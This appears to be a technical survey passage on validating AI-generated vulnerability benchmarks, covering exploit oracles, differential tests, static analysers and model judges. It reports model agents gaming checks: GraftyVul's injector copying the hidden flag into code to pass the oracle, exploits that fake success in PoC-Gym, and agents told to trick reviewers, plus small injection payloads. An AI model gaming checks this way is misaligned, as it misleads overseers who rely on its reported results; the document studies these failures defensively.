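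The researchers conclude that the difficulty is intrinsic to the task and does not depend on model size. Twenty-five candidates are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval around the 36% rate runs from about 20% to 55%, and the rate can't be compared directly with the 16.6% for Llama 3, because the contracts were simpler and nobody removed duplicates. The similar pattern of failures is better evidence for their conclusion than the rate is.

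### Two yields from one experiment

The 16.6% survival rate counts only distinct candidates. The same 32 contracts make up 3.2% of all 997 generations. The 16.6% rate measures how often a new edit was valid, and so how much checking each usable contract required. The builder's yield per call to the model was 3.2%.

The share of calls that produced a valid injection lies somewhere between 3.2% and about 32%. Neither of the earlier figures measures this share, because some of the 804 discarded duplicates were presumably copies of the 32 accepted contracts, and those copies were valid too. The model made ten attempts per pair, so each accepted contract can have appeared at most ten times, which sets the upper bound. The exact share depends on how often each text occurred, which the paper does not report.

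Where the checks stop matters just as much. A builder who accepted everything that compiled and ran would have reported a success rate of 78% for the same model on the same contracts.

### Comparing success rates between studies

Published injection success rates are mostly far higher than 16.6%. Lbath and colleagues compare AVIATOR with earlier systems' published figures and report that AVIATOR surpasses them. The table below adds the two other studies and lists what each one counted.

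| System | Rate | What counts as success | Who judged, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulGen | 69% | The intended weakness is present, on AVIATOR's reading | Figure from the developers' own paper |
| VGX | 90% | The same | Figure from the developers' own paper |
| VulScribeR | 82% | The same | An estimate, credited to the developers' paper |
| AVIATOR | 93% | The intended weakness is present; an attacker need not be able to exploit it | A formal verification tool on 34 and 38 functions, five runs each; three of the authors on 97 functions |
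| VICS with GPT-4o | 93% synthetic, 88% real | The code is vulnerable and otherwise works as before | Three of the authors, on 500 samples of each kind |
| Smart-contract study | 16.6% | The edit obeys the rules, ordinary behaviour is intact and an attacker can profit | One evaluator, on 193 distinct candidates |

These numbers can't be ranked against each other because they are based on different definitions of success. Yi and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a plain prompt and real code, produced a vulnerable, working program in 71% of cases. In another 28%, the program was vulnerable but the edit had broken something else. The same output would score 99% under AVIATOR's evaluation, which counts only whether a flaw is present.

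The denominators differ as well. AVIATOR's 93% on real code is 90 out of 97, after the judges set aside three functions they could not assess. Its overall figure, also 93%, is the average of this result and two others, 95% and 91%. The 95% comes from the test suite on which the researchers developed the system. The real-code sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 90 out of 97 runs from about 86% to 96%, which includes VGX's 90%.

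AVIATOR's success rate is also measured after its internal retries, whereas the smart-contract study counted every distinct attempt. On the harder of the two automatically checked sets, a single prompt to one model succeeded 31% of the time. The full workflow, with separate steps for analysis, injection, checking and repair, raised this to 85%, and training the injecting model further raised it to 91%.

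VulScribeR's 82% needs particular care because its pipeline does not test for the flaw. Its "verifier" is a lenient parser that discards output with severe syntax errors, 2% to 13% of the total. Daneshvar and colleagues say they wanted extra training data for detectors, not high-quality vulnerable samples. Some noise is tolerable in training data and may even help, but each wrong label in a benchmark adds an error to the score.

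The clearest evidence against ranking comes from Yi and colleagues, who ran VGX and VulGen on their own 1,000 samples and judged the output by their own definition. VGX succeeded on 30% of the synthetic samples and 28% of the real ones, and VulGen on 21% and 20%. Some of them had built both tools, so they probably used them correctly, although they were also presenting a new method that did better. They attribute the gap largely to the older tools being limited to single-line edits. But by their own count, about 63% of the original flaws in the real code involved only one line, so this limit can explain only part of VGX's fall from 90% to 28%. Differences in hosts, flaw classes and judging presumably explain the rest.

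Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the hosts and judges stay the same. On real code, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 71% with a plain prompt to 82% with examples and 88% with VICS. For CodeLlama, an older and weaker model, the figures were 20%, 64% and 68%. Good examples evidently help, especially with weaker models.

### Labelling without checks

Some benchmark builders skip the checks altogether. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find every flaw in a long file that contains several. They took 1,000 files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) in each of four languages, C, C++, Python and JavaScript. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, listed which of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses of 2024 would suit each file. The same model then rewrote each file in four versions, with one, three, five and nine of those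 weaknesses. This gives about 16,000 vulnerable files, though the figure in the paper's abstract is 40,000.

Each file's label is the list of flaws that the model was told to plant. The prompt asked for valid code, working functions and no telltale comments, but the paper reports no step that confirmed any of this, such as compilation, tests, static analysis or human review. The paper calls the model that chose the flaws an "Oracle", but this model only predicted which flaws would fit and never examined the finished files. It was also one of the five detectors under test.

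The main finding is that detectors miss a larger share of the flaws when a file contains more of them. In C files, the recall of the best detector, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 94% with one flaw to 62% with three, 54% with five and 46% with nine. Pushkar and colleagues conclude that models stop searching after they have found a few, which may well be right. But planting nine flaws in one file is also harder than planting one, and a perfect detector would produce the same figures if the injecting model had planted only 94%, 62%, 54% and 46% of the flaws it was asked to plant. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Checking a random sample of the nine-flaw files by hand would have helped considerably.

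Precision, the share of a detector's reports that match the label, is also hard to interpret. It is at least 0.98 in 77 of the 80 combinations of detector, language and number of flaws, and often exactly 1. Long files from public repositories surely contain some flaws that were not planted, and detectors usually raise some false alarms, so one would expect more reports that don't match the label. The paper does not explain why there are so few. The four rows for Mistral in Python also repeat its rows for C to the last decimal, which looks like a copying error.

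### Unplanned flaws in the host code

Pushkar and colleagues assume that their original files are free of vulnerabilities, and acknowledge that a detector that finds a real one will be marked as giving a false positive. Screening reduces this problem but can't remove it, because an analyser finds only the kinds of flaw it was built for and reports nothing when it fails to run. In the smart-contract study, 13 of the 32 accepted items come from four old contracts on which Remix, Slither and Solhint all failed, so the lack of warnings from these tools is not evidence that the contracts were free of flaws. Patched code may also contain flaws that the patch didn't fix, so Yi and colleagues inspected all 1,000 of their host samples by hand.

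Unplanned flaws distort results most when the unmodified host serves as the safe half of a pair. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs labeled safe contain an unplanned flaw, and that two detectors never raise a false alarm. One detector finds half of the flaws and reports 50 of these programs, so its measured false-positive rate is 5%. The other finds 90% of the flaws, so its measured rate is 9% and it looks worse even though it is the better detector.

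The modified program also contains the unplanned flaw. If the task is only to say whether a program is vulnerable, a detector can miss the planted flaw, report the unplanned one and still get credit. If the detector must also give the flaw's class or line, a correct report of the unplanned flaw counts as a mistake.

Screening hosts with the same tools that are later tested can bias the results. Migliaccio and colleagues checked their hosts with Remix, Slither and Solhint, then measured how well these three tools found the planted flaws. Slither had no false positives on the 19 contracts it could analyse. But most of those contracts derive from hosts on which the tools had already found little or nothing, so false alarms were unlikely. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often Slither would raise false alarms on ordinary code.

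With paired items, a builder can ignore any report that appears in the same place in both versions, because the planted edit did not cause it. This avoids penalising correct reports of flaws already in the host, but it also leaves real false alarms about the host uncounted. To measure false alarms, someone has to check which reports are correct in a sample from the supposedly safe code. Until then, "no known flaw" is a more accurate label for the unmodified host than "safe".

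## Proving the flaw by running an exploit

In the smart-contract study, the evaluator confirmed each flaw by working through an attack by hand. A builder who scripts the attack can repeat it easily, and can also run it on the unmodified program to check that the planted edit is what makes the attack possible.

### The differential test

A differential test compares the original program with the modified one. The exploit must fail on the original and succeed on the modified program, while the regression tests, which check the program's ordinary functions, must pass on both.

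In the invoice shop, for example, the builder could give customer 8 an invoice with a random number. The exploit logs in as customer 7 and requests the year `2026 OR 1=1`, and the oracle searches the response for customer 8's invoice number. A valid candidate produces these results:

| Request by customer 7 | Original program | Modified program |
|---|---|---|
| `2026 OR 1=1` (exploit) | Customer 8's invoice number does not appear | Customer 8's invoice number appears |
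| `2026` (regression test) | Only customer 7's invoices appear | Only customer 7's invoices appear |

Benchmarks of mined flaws use the same test, but compare the flawed program with the officially fixed version instead of the original. In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) required each exploit to trigger a memory error before the patch and none after it. They found and corrected 17 faulty cases this way. *Vul4Py* (2026), a set of Python flaws, also requires the project's functional tests to pass on both versions. Its curators confirm by hand that each exploit test concerns the reported flaw, because a test added with a security fix may check something else.

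One run may not be enough if a flaw depends on timing or memory layout. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) therefore runs each exploit several times. At least one run on the vulnerable version must produce the expected type of error, and the fixed version must block every run. If an incomplete fix still lets the exploit through on one attempt in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have an 11% chance.

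A passed differential test bears on the five validity conditions as follows.

| Condition | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| An attacker can trigger the flaw | Established, if the oracle is reliable and the exploit uses only the access that the attacker would have |
| The flaw belongs to the class on the label | Left open |
| The planted edit causes the flaw | Established, because nothing else differs between the runs. If the edit contains several changes, the test does not identify the one responsible |
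| The program otherwise works as before | Established only for behaviour that the regression tests check |
| Surface clues do not reveal the label | Not tested |

The exploit does not establish the flaw's class, because different flaws can cause the same harm, as with the candidate that dropped the restriction to the customer's own invoices. The regression test in the table would reject that candidate, but only because it checks that no other customer's invoices appear. The candidate would pass a test that checked only whether customer 7's invoices appear.

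Regression tests also have to reach the code that the edit changed. *SECODEPLT* (2024), a benchmark of about 5,900 samples in Python, C, C++ and Java, has Python tests that execute 90.92% of the lines on average, though a test can execute a line without checking its result. For C and C++, *SECODEPLT* starts from the exploit input, which is known to reach the vulnerable function, and uses a fuzzer to run variations of that input on the patched program. It keeps the inputs that do not crash the program as functional tests.

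### Reaching, corrupting and propagating

Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, addresses a similar problem in software testing. It measures the quality of a test suite by making small changes to a program and counting how many of the changed versions, called mutants, the tests detect. To detect a mutant, a test has to reach the changed code, make some value differ from what the original program would have held, and propagate that difference to an output that the test checks.

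An exploit has to do the same, and the failed invoice candidates stop it at different steps. In the version where nothing calls `find_invoices`, no request reaches the changed code. In the version that converts the year to an integer, ordinary years reach the query, but no value that reaches it can change its structure. If the query returned everyone's invoices and the page then removed the ones belonging to other customers, the exploit would corrupt the state without any effect the attacker could see.

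Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can detect them. In the C example with the 256-byte space, changing the check `len > 256` to `len >= 257` gives an equivalent mutant, because `len` is a whole number. Changing it to `len > 257` plants a real flaw, but only a length of exactly 257 triggers it. Even then, the extra byte may land in unused memory and the program may carry on normally.

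No method can decide in every case whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program, so a failed exploit is ambiguous. The candidate may be harmless, or the flaw may be real and the exploit inadequate. Discarding every unproven candidate is still the right policy for a set of vulnerable items, although the benchmark will then over-represent flaws that are easy to exploit. The builder should not reuse the discarded candidates as safe items, because some of them are probably vulnerable.

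### Choosing an oracle

The differential test is only as good as the oracle that decides whether the exploit worked. Four kinds are common.

| Oracle | Evidence of success | Flaws it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-error detector | The program makes an invalid memory access | Buffer overflows, use-after-free | Does not recognise flaws that break no memory rule |
| Hidden secret | The exploit reads or changes a value that the attacker should not reach | SQL injection, path traversal, command injection, authentication bypass | The secret may leak by another route |
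| Security unit test | A hostile input produces a forbidden result, delay or side effect | Faulty input validation, unsafe redirects, some denial of service | A flawed function may be out of an attacker's reach |
| Change of state | Stored data or an outside event violates a stated rule | Missing authorisation, business-logic flaws | Somebody has to state the rule |

#### Memory-error detectors

A memory-error detector, or sanitizer, is a set of checks that the compiler adds to a C or C++ program to stop it at an invalid memory access. It would catch the 257th byte even if the program would otherwise have kept running. Its report also names the type of error, which is some evidence of the vulnerability's class.

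However, a sanitizer can't recognise a flaw like CVE-2026-24061 in the remote-login program telnetd, because exploiting it involves only valid memory accesses. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa et al., 2026) explains that a remote user could set a variable that telnetd passed to the login program as an argument, and this argument could make the login program skip the password check.

A sanitizer can also report errors of little use to an attacker, such as reading one byte too many. Shakevsky and colleagues therefore distinguish a proof of vulnerability, which shows a program violating a security property in isolation, from a proof of exploitability, which shows an attacker gaining some capability over a deployed system. Their scan of 50 open-source projects produced 1,212 proofs of vulnerability but only 510 of exploitability. In the operating system FreeBSD, the numbers were 180 and 3. Their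 system may have failed to write some possible exploits, which would explain part of the gap, but a builder who accepts any sanitizer report is using a looser definition of a valid item than one who requires proof of exploitability.

#### Hidden secrets

For web applications, the oracle usually checks whether the exploit has exposed a secret. In *CrossPloit* (2026), an SQL injection succeeds if the response contains a "canary" row that the builders put in a database table for this purpose. A path traversal, where the attacker escapes the folder that the program is supposed to serve, succeeds if the attacker can read a chosen file outside that folder. A code execution exploit succeeds if it creates a file at an agreed path.

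Such oracles test for a capability, so each covers many classes. Shakevsky and colleagues calculate that their code-execution oracle can validate nine of the ten most actively exploited weakness classes of 2025. This is efficient, but a passed test gives almost no evidence that the class label is correct, because command injection, unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from untrusted data) and an out-of-bounds write can all end in code execution.

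Cross-site scripting is the exception among the ten, since it does its harm in another user's browser. *CrossPloit* accepts a cross-site scripting exploit if the response contains the injected script verbatim and the server labels the response as HTML. This is a reasonable approximation, but a script inside an HTML comment would meet the criterion without running.

#### Security unit tests

A security unit test calls a function directly with a hostile input. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, give the example of a function that may redirect users only to `example.com` and its subdomains. The secure version checks that the address equals `example.com` or ends in `.example.com`. The insecure version omits the dot:

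```python
if target_url.netloc.endswith("example.com"):
    return target
```

Both versions accept `music.example.com`, so both pass the functional test. The insecure version also accepts `attack-example.com`, which anybody could register, so it fails the security test. Both versions reject `attack.com/example.com`, the address used in another security test. That test alone would not have shown the flaw because, as with mutants, the input has to exercise the particular mistake.

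Peng and colleagues also measure running time, to catch denial of service, and check whether data has changed, to catch SQL injection. These tests measure what the code does, so they are less sensitive than static rules to how it is written. But they don't show that an attacker could reach the function in a complete program.

*SECODEPLT* uses such tests to check variants of a smaller set of examples. Its developers wrote or validated by hand a vulnerable version, a patched version and tests for each of about 1,600 starting samples. A language model then reworded the task descriptions, renamed variables and functions, and reordered interchangeable instructions. The developers reran the tests on every variant and kept it only if both versions passed the functional tests and only the patched version passed the security tests. They generated a replacement for each variant that failed.

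The changes leave the program's logic intact, so the original exploit still works once the same renaming is applied to it. This makes the flaw easy to prove in each sample, although up to ten samples then contain essentially the same flaw.

#### Changes of state

Some flaws, such as a shop paying the same refund twice if a customer clicks at the right moment, involve neither a hostile string nor a leaked secret. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tests for such flaws by watching for a change in stored data, protected content in a response, or an outside event. The specification for each flaw states who is acting, what the program must protect, and which condition must hold. In the shop, the oracle would count refunds per order, and a second refund would prove the flaw only if a rule limited each order to one.

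Its builders start each validation from a fresh state and check that the oracle is negative before the exploit runs. They also check that the oracle sends no requests to the application, since a request could itself cause the change the oracle detects.

#### Flaws that resist a short exploit

These oracles often don't work for weak cryptography. For CWE-338, the use of a weak random-number generator, *SECODEPLT* relies on a static rule. A password-reset code from Python's ordinary `random` module looks as random as one from its secure `secrets` module, so a test can't tell them apart from a single request. An attacker can predict later codes from `random`, but only after reconstructing the generator's internal state, which ordinarily takes 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs. A benchmark builder could script that attack with some effort. For an outdated password hash such as MD5, whether an attack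 succeeds depends on how guessable the passwords are and how much computing power the attacker has.

In such cases, a rule that looks for the weak function is probably a more practical check. It confirms that the weakness is present but doesn't show whether an attacker could use it.

### Exploits that succeed without the flaw

An exploit written by a language model needs checking too, because it may produce the expected effect without using the vulnerability. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had models write exploits for 20 published Java vulnerabilities. In 116 of 338 runs, the exploit appeared to work, in that it finished normally, printed a success marker and, if the researchers had supplied a path through the code, reached the end of that path. The researchers then traced which lines each of these exploits had executed and found that only 65 had reached the vulnerable code.

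Some of the other 51 were simulations. For a flaw in an archive-extraction library, one model wrote its own faulty extraction code, attacked that, and never called the library's extraction routine. Another exploit was supposed to create a file by injecting a command, but it created the file by calling a library function in the normal way. A third printed its success message whether or not the attack had worked.

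A differential test would probably have caught many of these, because an exploit that never touches the flaw should work just as well on the fixed version. Gezgin and colleagues judged success only on the vulnerable version, so their result mainly measures what goes wrong without the comparison. Tracing can add information about which part of a large edit the exploit passes through. But reaching the vulnerable code is only the first of the three steps, and a harmless input can do it.

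Builders can also ban specific shortcuts. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) rejects any command-injection exploit that runs the command directly instead of making the vulnerable library run it.

An exploit oracle can be very accurate when the exploits are fixed in advance. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can be led to introduce vulnerabilities, and each task comes with at least one exploit that has already worked on a reference version. The paper describes a manual rerun of 100 reported successes, 20 from each of five CWE classes, which confirmed all of them. The true error rate for those classes is therefore probably below 4%. A system that has to write both the flaw and the exploit can fail in more ways.

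### GraftyVul

In *GraftyVul*, Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) built such a system. It takes flaws that the security company Nullify found by scanning its clients' software and recreates them in five web applications, written in Python, TypeScript, Go, Java and C#. All five are demonstration or reference programs, and the researchers wrote two of them.

People prepared three scripts for each host. One builds the program and hides a secret string, the flag, where normal use can't reach it. Another checks whether an exploit has read or changed the flag, and the last runs the regression tests. Five language-model agents do the rest:

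1. The code context agent traces the original flaw from source to sink and describes how it works.
2. The instruction agent plans a similar vulnerable feature for the host. It writes instructions for the injector, a description of the flaw, and a list of acceptance criteria.
3. The injection agent writes the feature. It doesn't see the acceptance criteria, and it may submit its work only when the regression tests pass.
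4. The exploit agent writes a script that must fail on the original program and succeed on the modified one.
5. The review agent checks the result against the acceptance criteria and the original flaw, and judges whether the exploit really uses the planted flaw.

If the exploit or the review fails, the agents try again with feedback, and the system gives up after three rejections.

In one published example, the injector added a page to a Python application that creates a database account for each new client. The page pastes the client's chosen password into an SQL command. The exploit sends a password that closes the quotation mark and adds a query for the row that contains the flag.

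The example also shows a limit of the differential test. The original application has no such page, so the exploit was bound to fail there, and the existing regression tests don't cover the new page. When the planted edit is a whole feature, a better comparison would be a safe version of that feature, here the same page with the password properly escaped.

Of 1,361 completed runs, 301 (22.1%) produced a sample that passed every automated check. Human reviewers rejected 89 of these (29.6%), which left 212, or 15.6% of the runs. At the reported average of $2.69 per run, each accepted sample cost about $17, excluding the cost of human review.

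The 212 samples cover 23 of the 35 CWE classes that the researchers attempted. Some of the missing classes may be hard to plant, but Ram and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle also limits which classes can be included, because every flaw has to let the attacker read or change the flag.

### Why the oracle accepted 89 invalid samples

In all 89 rejected samples, the injection agent had found the flag in the running environment and copied it into the new feature. An invented version for the invoice shop could look like this:

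```python
def find_invoices(user, year):
    if "OR 1=1" in year:
        return [("FLAG-7c1e", 0)]      # copied from the environment
    sql = "SELECT id, total FROM invoices WHERE owner = ? AND year = ?"
    return db.execute(sql, (user, year)).fetchall()
```

The query is safe, so there is no SQL injection. But an exploit that sends `2026 OR 1=1` receives the flag from the modified program and not from the original. Ordinary requests work as before, so the regression tests pass. The oracle checked that the program output the flag but could not determine where the program got it. The review agent was supposed to catch exploits that bypassed the intended flaw, but it missed these cases.

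The simplest remedy is to search the edit for the text of the flag, although an agent could defeat this by encoding the string or splitting it in two. It is safer to replace the flag with a new random one after the injection agent has finished, so that an exploit relying on a copied flag returns the wrong string. Shakevsky and colleagues use a similar design, in which the oracle generates a secret for each challenge and treats the model that writes the exploit as untrusted. Their target is existing software, so nobody has a chance to write the secret into it, but a fresh secret would work just as well for planted flaws.

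Changing the flag would not stop an injector that wrote code to look up the current flag and return it in response to a special word. That code would contain a real back door, but not an SQL injection, and a programmer would be unlikely to write it by mistake. To catch it, the builder can repair only the weakness named on the label and rerun the exploit. If the exploit still works, it didn't depend on that weakness. In the invented example, the builder would notice the problem immediately because the query needs no repair.

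### Testing the checks with bad injections

Ram and colleagues also tested their checks by telling the injection agent to cheat. They used six findings that the system normally recreated in 84% of attempts, and gave the agent four instructions. Some of the samples that passed were valid, because feedback from the checks had steered the agent back to planting a proper flaw. The researchers therefore inspected the samples and also reported how often an invalid one passed.

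| Instruction to the injection agent | All samples that passed | Invalid samples that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial: ignore the plan and plant some random flaw | 17% | 8.5% |
| Off-target: plant a flaw of a different CWE class that still meets the criteria | 39% | 11.1% |
| Vacuous: make cosmetic changes and trick the exploit agent into getting the flag another way | 11% | 0% |
| Contrived: persuade the reviewer to accept an obviously artificial flaw | 44% | 33.3% |

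Running an exploit filters out cosmetic edits, because they create no flaw to exploit. A contrived flaw can still be exploitable, so only the review agent's judgement can keep it out of the dataset. Ram and colleagues regard contrivance as the main remaining threat to the dataset's quality.

The percentages are rough. Most of them fit 18 runs per instruction, or three for each finding, though no whole number of runs out of 18 gives 8.5%. If 18 is about right, the 95% confidence interval is 16% to 56% for contrived flaws and 0% to 18% for vacuous edits.

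These figures also don't show the share of bad samples in the finished dataset, which depends on how often the injector produces them without being told to. Suppose one attempt in five is contrived and a third of those pass. If 84% of the other attempts pass, contrived samples make up about 9% of the accepted set. If only 22% of the others pass, roughly the rate in the main run, the share is about 27%.

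The descriptions of the four instructions don't mention copying the flag into the code, but the injection agent did this unprompted in 89 of the 301 samples that passed. A test with deliberately bad samples measures resistance to the kinds of cheating that somebody anticipated, so it can't replace reading some of the accepted samples.

### The matching audit

Ram and colleagues did have people read some of the samples, but to check whether the planted flaws still resembled the originals. Three annotators (two doctoral students and a Nullify engineer) tried to match 42 samples to the ten Nullify findings they were derived from. They were right 59.5% of the time on average, equivalent to 75 of 126 judgements, compared with 10% for guessing. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.481, which is usually considered moderate.

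The result is good evidence that many samples keep recognisable features of the original flaw, which supports the claim that they derive from real software but is not evidence that they are valid. An annotator could correctly match a page for creating database accounts to its source even if the page contained a copied flag and no SQL injection. The sources were static-analysis reports, so a faithful copy could also inherit a mistake in the report.

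Wrong matches are just as hard to interpret. A valid sample may be difficult to match to its source because two of the ten findings are similar, or because the flaw looks different in another language. Moderate agreement shows only that the annotators often chose the same source, whether or not it was the right one.

The audit's most useful result for validity was the accidental discovery of the samples with copied flags, which had passed the exploit test, the regression tests and the automated review.

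## Checking with static analysers and language-model judges

Exploits take work to write, and some classes of flaw have no practical oracle. Many builders therefore use a static analyser or a language-model judge, which takes less work and doesn't require running the code. Both can process thousands of candidates, but they make mistakes often enough to change what ends up in the benchmark.

### What a static analyser examines

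A static analyser applies fixed rules to a program's code. The simplest rules match patterns, such as any call to the outdated hash function MD5. Other rules follow data and list sources, sinks and the operations that make data safe. The analyser reports any route from a source to a sink that passes through none of those operations. *The Language of Security* (2026) explains that GitHub's analyser CodeQL converts the code into a relational database, and each rule is a query on that database.

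In the invoice shop, a pattern rule might report any SQL text with a variable pasted into it. It would flag the genuine injection, but also the versions with the constant year, the integer conversion and the missing caller, because `find_invoices` is the same in all four. A data-flow rule should do better, because it would find no route from a request to the query if the year is constant or nothing calls the function. It would also accept the integer conversion if the rule's author had listed `int()` as a safe operation.

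If the shop cleaned the year with a function of its own, the analyser would probably not recognise it and would raise a false alarm. An analyser can also miss real flaws. The check `len > 257` in front of a 256-byte space is wrong only for the value 257, so an analyser that registers only the presence of a check will report nothing. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) likewise attributes CodeQL's errors to overestimating the danger of some patterns and missing flaws that require reasoning about particular paths, values or runtime behaviour.

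An analyser can also miss a flaw in a real program that it finds in a toy one. The Clang Static Analyzer's regression tests include a short function that copies data to a null pointer, and the analyser reports the mistake. Kashyap and colleagues planted the same mistake in the search utility grep, where the null value came from one of the program's existing variables, and the analyser missed it.

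### What an alarm or silence is worth

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, measured how often CodeQL and Semgrep, another widely used analyser, agreed with reviewers' labels. GPT-4o wrote 1,080 Python programs for 108 tasks, each targeting one CWE class. One reviewer labelled every program for its target class, and another independently labelled 108 of them, with almost perfect agreement. By these labels, 39% of the programs were vulnerable. The last column below is derived from their figures.

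| Tool | Share of flaws reported | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 32% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 30% |
| Both raise an alarm | 30% | 76% | Not applicable |

When CodeQL reports no flaw, the chance that a program has one falls only from 39% to 32%, so a clean result is weak evidence that the program is safe. An alarm is better evidence, but a third of CodeQL's alarms and almost half of Semgrep's were wrong. These errors are not visible in the totals. Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, almost the same as the reviewers' 61%, but more than a third of its individual labels were wrong.

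In one program that neither tool flagged, a function was supposed to redirect users only to `example.com`. It checked the address with a text pattern but never validated the host name, so an address like `https://example.com@evil.com` might pass. A browser treats the part before the `@` as a user name and goes to `evil.com`.

These figures come from one model's short Python programs, and the tools may do better or worse on planted flaws. But researchers often rely on such tools alone. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine studies of secure code generation from 2025. Eight used static analysers to evaluate the code, and four of those eight included no manual inspection.

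### Circular selection

If a builder accepts only the candidates that an analyser reports, the benchmark will contain only flaws that this analyser can find. The figures from Firouzi and Ghafari show how much this could matter. Suppose somebody built a benchmark from their vulnerable programs and then tested the same two tools on it:

| Flaws in the benchmark | CodeQL's recall | Semgrep's recall |
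|---|---|---|
| All that the reviewers confirmed | 34% | 54% |
| Only those that CodeQL reported | 100% | 88% |
| Only those that Semgrep reported | 56% | 100% |

Keeping only the flaws that CodeQL detects reverses the ranking. It also raises Semgrep's recall from 54% to 88%, because the two tools tend to find the same flaws. A language model would get no credit for finding flaws that CodeQL misses.

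The origin of the flaws can favour a tool even when every item is valid. Kashyap and colleagues took examples from the documentation and tests of two analysers, Clang and Infer, and planted them in real programs. In grep, Clang in its default mode found 69% of the flaws that came from its own examples, and Infer found 45% of them. Of the flaws from Infer's examples, Infer found 50% and Clang found 37%. But in the web server nginx, Clang led on both sets, so the origin of the flaws doesn't always decide the result. They argue that the technique for creating a benchmark should be independent of the techniques under test, because otherwise the benchmark won't reveal the limitations they share.

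They make this objection to EvilCoder, which uses static analysis to decide where to plant its flaws. Pewny and Holz point out that missing a route from source to sink matters less for EvilCoder than for a bug finder, because EvilCoder loses only one opportunity to plant a flaw. That is true of the number of flaws, but the missed routes also affect which kinds of flaw get planted. EvilCoder has particular trouble when two pointers refer to the same memory, a hard problem for static analysis in general, so the corpus will contain few flaws of this kind. An analyser with the same weakness will therefore score better than it should.

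*HexaCoder* is a more complete case of circularity, although it produces training data and not a benchmark. Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024), in *HexaCoder*, used CodeQL at every stage:

1. They started with 2,042 programs written by older language models, in each of which CodeQL had confirmed a flaw of a targeted class.
2. GPT-4 received each program with CodeQL's report and a hint about the remedy, and rewrote the program.
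3. CodeQL checked the result. It reported nothing in 1,776 cases (87%), and these became the "secure" halves of the training pairs.
4. After training other models on the pairs, the researchers used CodeQL to count the vulnerable programs that the models wrote. For one model, CodeGen-2B, the count fell from 456 to 65 with the full method, which also has the model choose its libraries before it writes the code.

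The fall is so large that much of it is probably real. But a model that had only learned to write code that CodeQL doesn't report would get the same score in this experiment. The method also covers only 11 CWE classes, chosen because static analysis can identify them. Hajipour and colleagues acknowledge that static analysers give only approximate results. If a benchmark used the same procedure, the only evidence that the safe half of each pair was safe would be that CodeQL reported nothing.

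An example from Hajipour and colleagues shows that an analyser can confirm a weakness that is hardly a vulnerability. A C function reads a number from the keyboard and doubles it, so a large enough number causes an integer overflow (CWE-190). It is hard to see whom an attacker could harm by typing that number. Hajipour and colleagues chose the example for its simplicity, and their other samples are more complex.

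Adding a second analyser reduces dependence on the quirks of the first. Li (2025) screens model-written training data with both CodeQL and SonarQube. A second analyser doesn't help with flaws that both tools miss, which made up 42% of all flaws in Firouzi and Ghafari's data. A builder can avoid the circularity by confirming flaws through execution, as *Toward Secure Code Generation* does for 255 Python tasks in 77 CWE classes. If that is impractical, the builder should at least record which tool selected each item, so that nobody uses those items to rank that tool.

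### How a model judge works

A model judge checks whether a candidate contains the intended flaw. Unlike a static analyser, it doesn't need a rule for every library or sanitising function, and it can take into account who the attacker is. Its answer depends heavily on its instructions and input.

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes detailed instructions for a language-model judge. OpenAnt, from the security company Knostic, looks for unknown vulnerabilities in existing software, but the same instructions would suit planted flaws. The model must reason as a remote attacker who has only a browser, with no access to the server and no administrator's password. It must try several lines of attack before concluding that there is no vulnerability, because Korda and Evron found that a model often missed flaws when it tried only one. It must also record which step of each attempt failed and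 why. The attack must harm somebody other than the attacker, a rule that would probably exclude the number-doubling function.

The judge also needs more code than the edited function. OpenAnt supplies each function and the functions it calls, to a depth of three by default, and lets the model search the rest of the program for callers and checks. For planted flaws, the builder should remove the injecting model's explanation and any comment such as `// VULN HERE`, because either could lead the judge to accept the flaw without analysing it.

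#### Whether to reveal the intended label

It is less clear whether the judge should be told which flaw the injecting model was supposed to plant. Naming the class focuses the judge's attention, but it also suggests the answer. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) named the class in its judge's prompt because models are unreliable at identifying it themselves. In its tests, GPT-4o chose the right class for only 43% of programs. A benchmark builder who withheld the class and required the judge to name it exactly would therefore have rejected many valid items.

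Simply asking whether a program is vulnerable can be even worse. Mou and colleagues tested this on 531 programs, apparently 477 vulnerable and 54 safe. GPT-4o's published scores imply that it called 52 of the 54 safe programs vulnerable. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 94.62%, slightly below the 94.64% for answering "vulnerable" every time. Some of the safe programs may contain flaws that their labels don't cover, but a judge that calls nearly every program vulnerable is useless as a filter.

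A reasonable compromise is to ask the judge to describe any flaw and an attack on it without showing it the label, and then to compare that description with the acceptance criteria in a separate step. The builder can also give the judge some candidates with deliberately wrong labels and count how many it confirms.

#### Using a different model

The model that planted a flaw may misunderstand the code in the same way when it judges the result, which is a good reason to use a judge from another developer's family of models. The direct evidence for this is mixed. In tests by Mou and colleagues, all four commercial models recognised a smaller share of the flaws in their own programs than in programs by OpenAI's older Codex. GPT-4o's share fell from almost 100% on Codex's programs to 63% on its own. But the share for Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 40% to 88%. The two tests used different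 programs and, apparently, labels from different sources, so neither result is conclusive.

### Agreement with human experts

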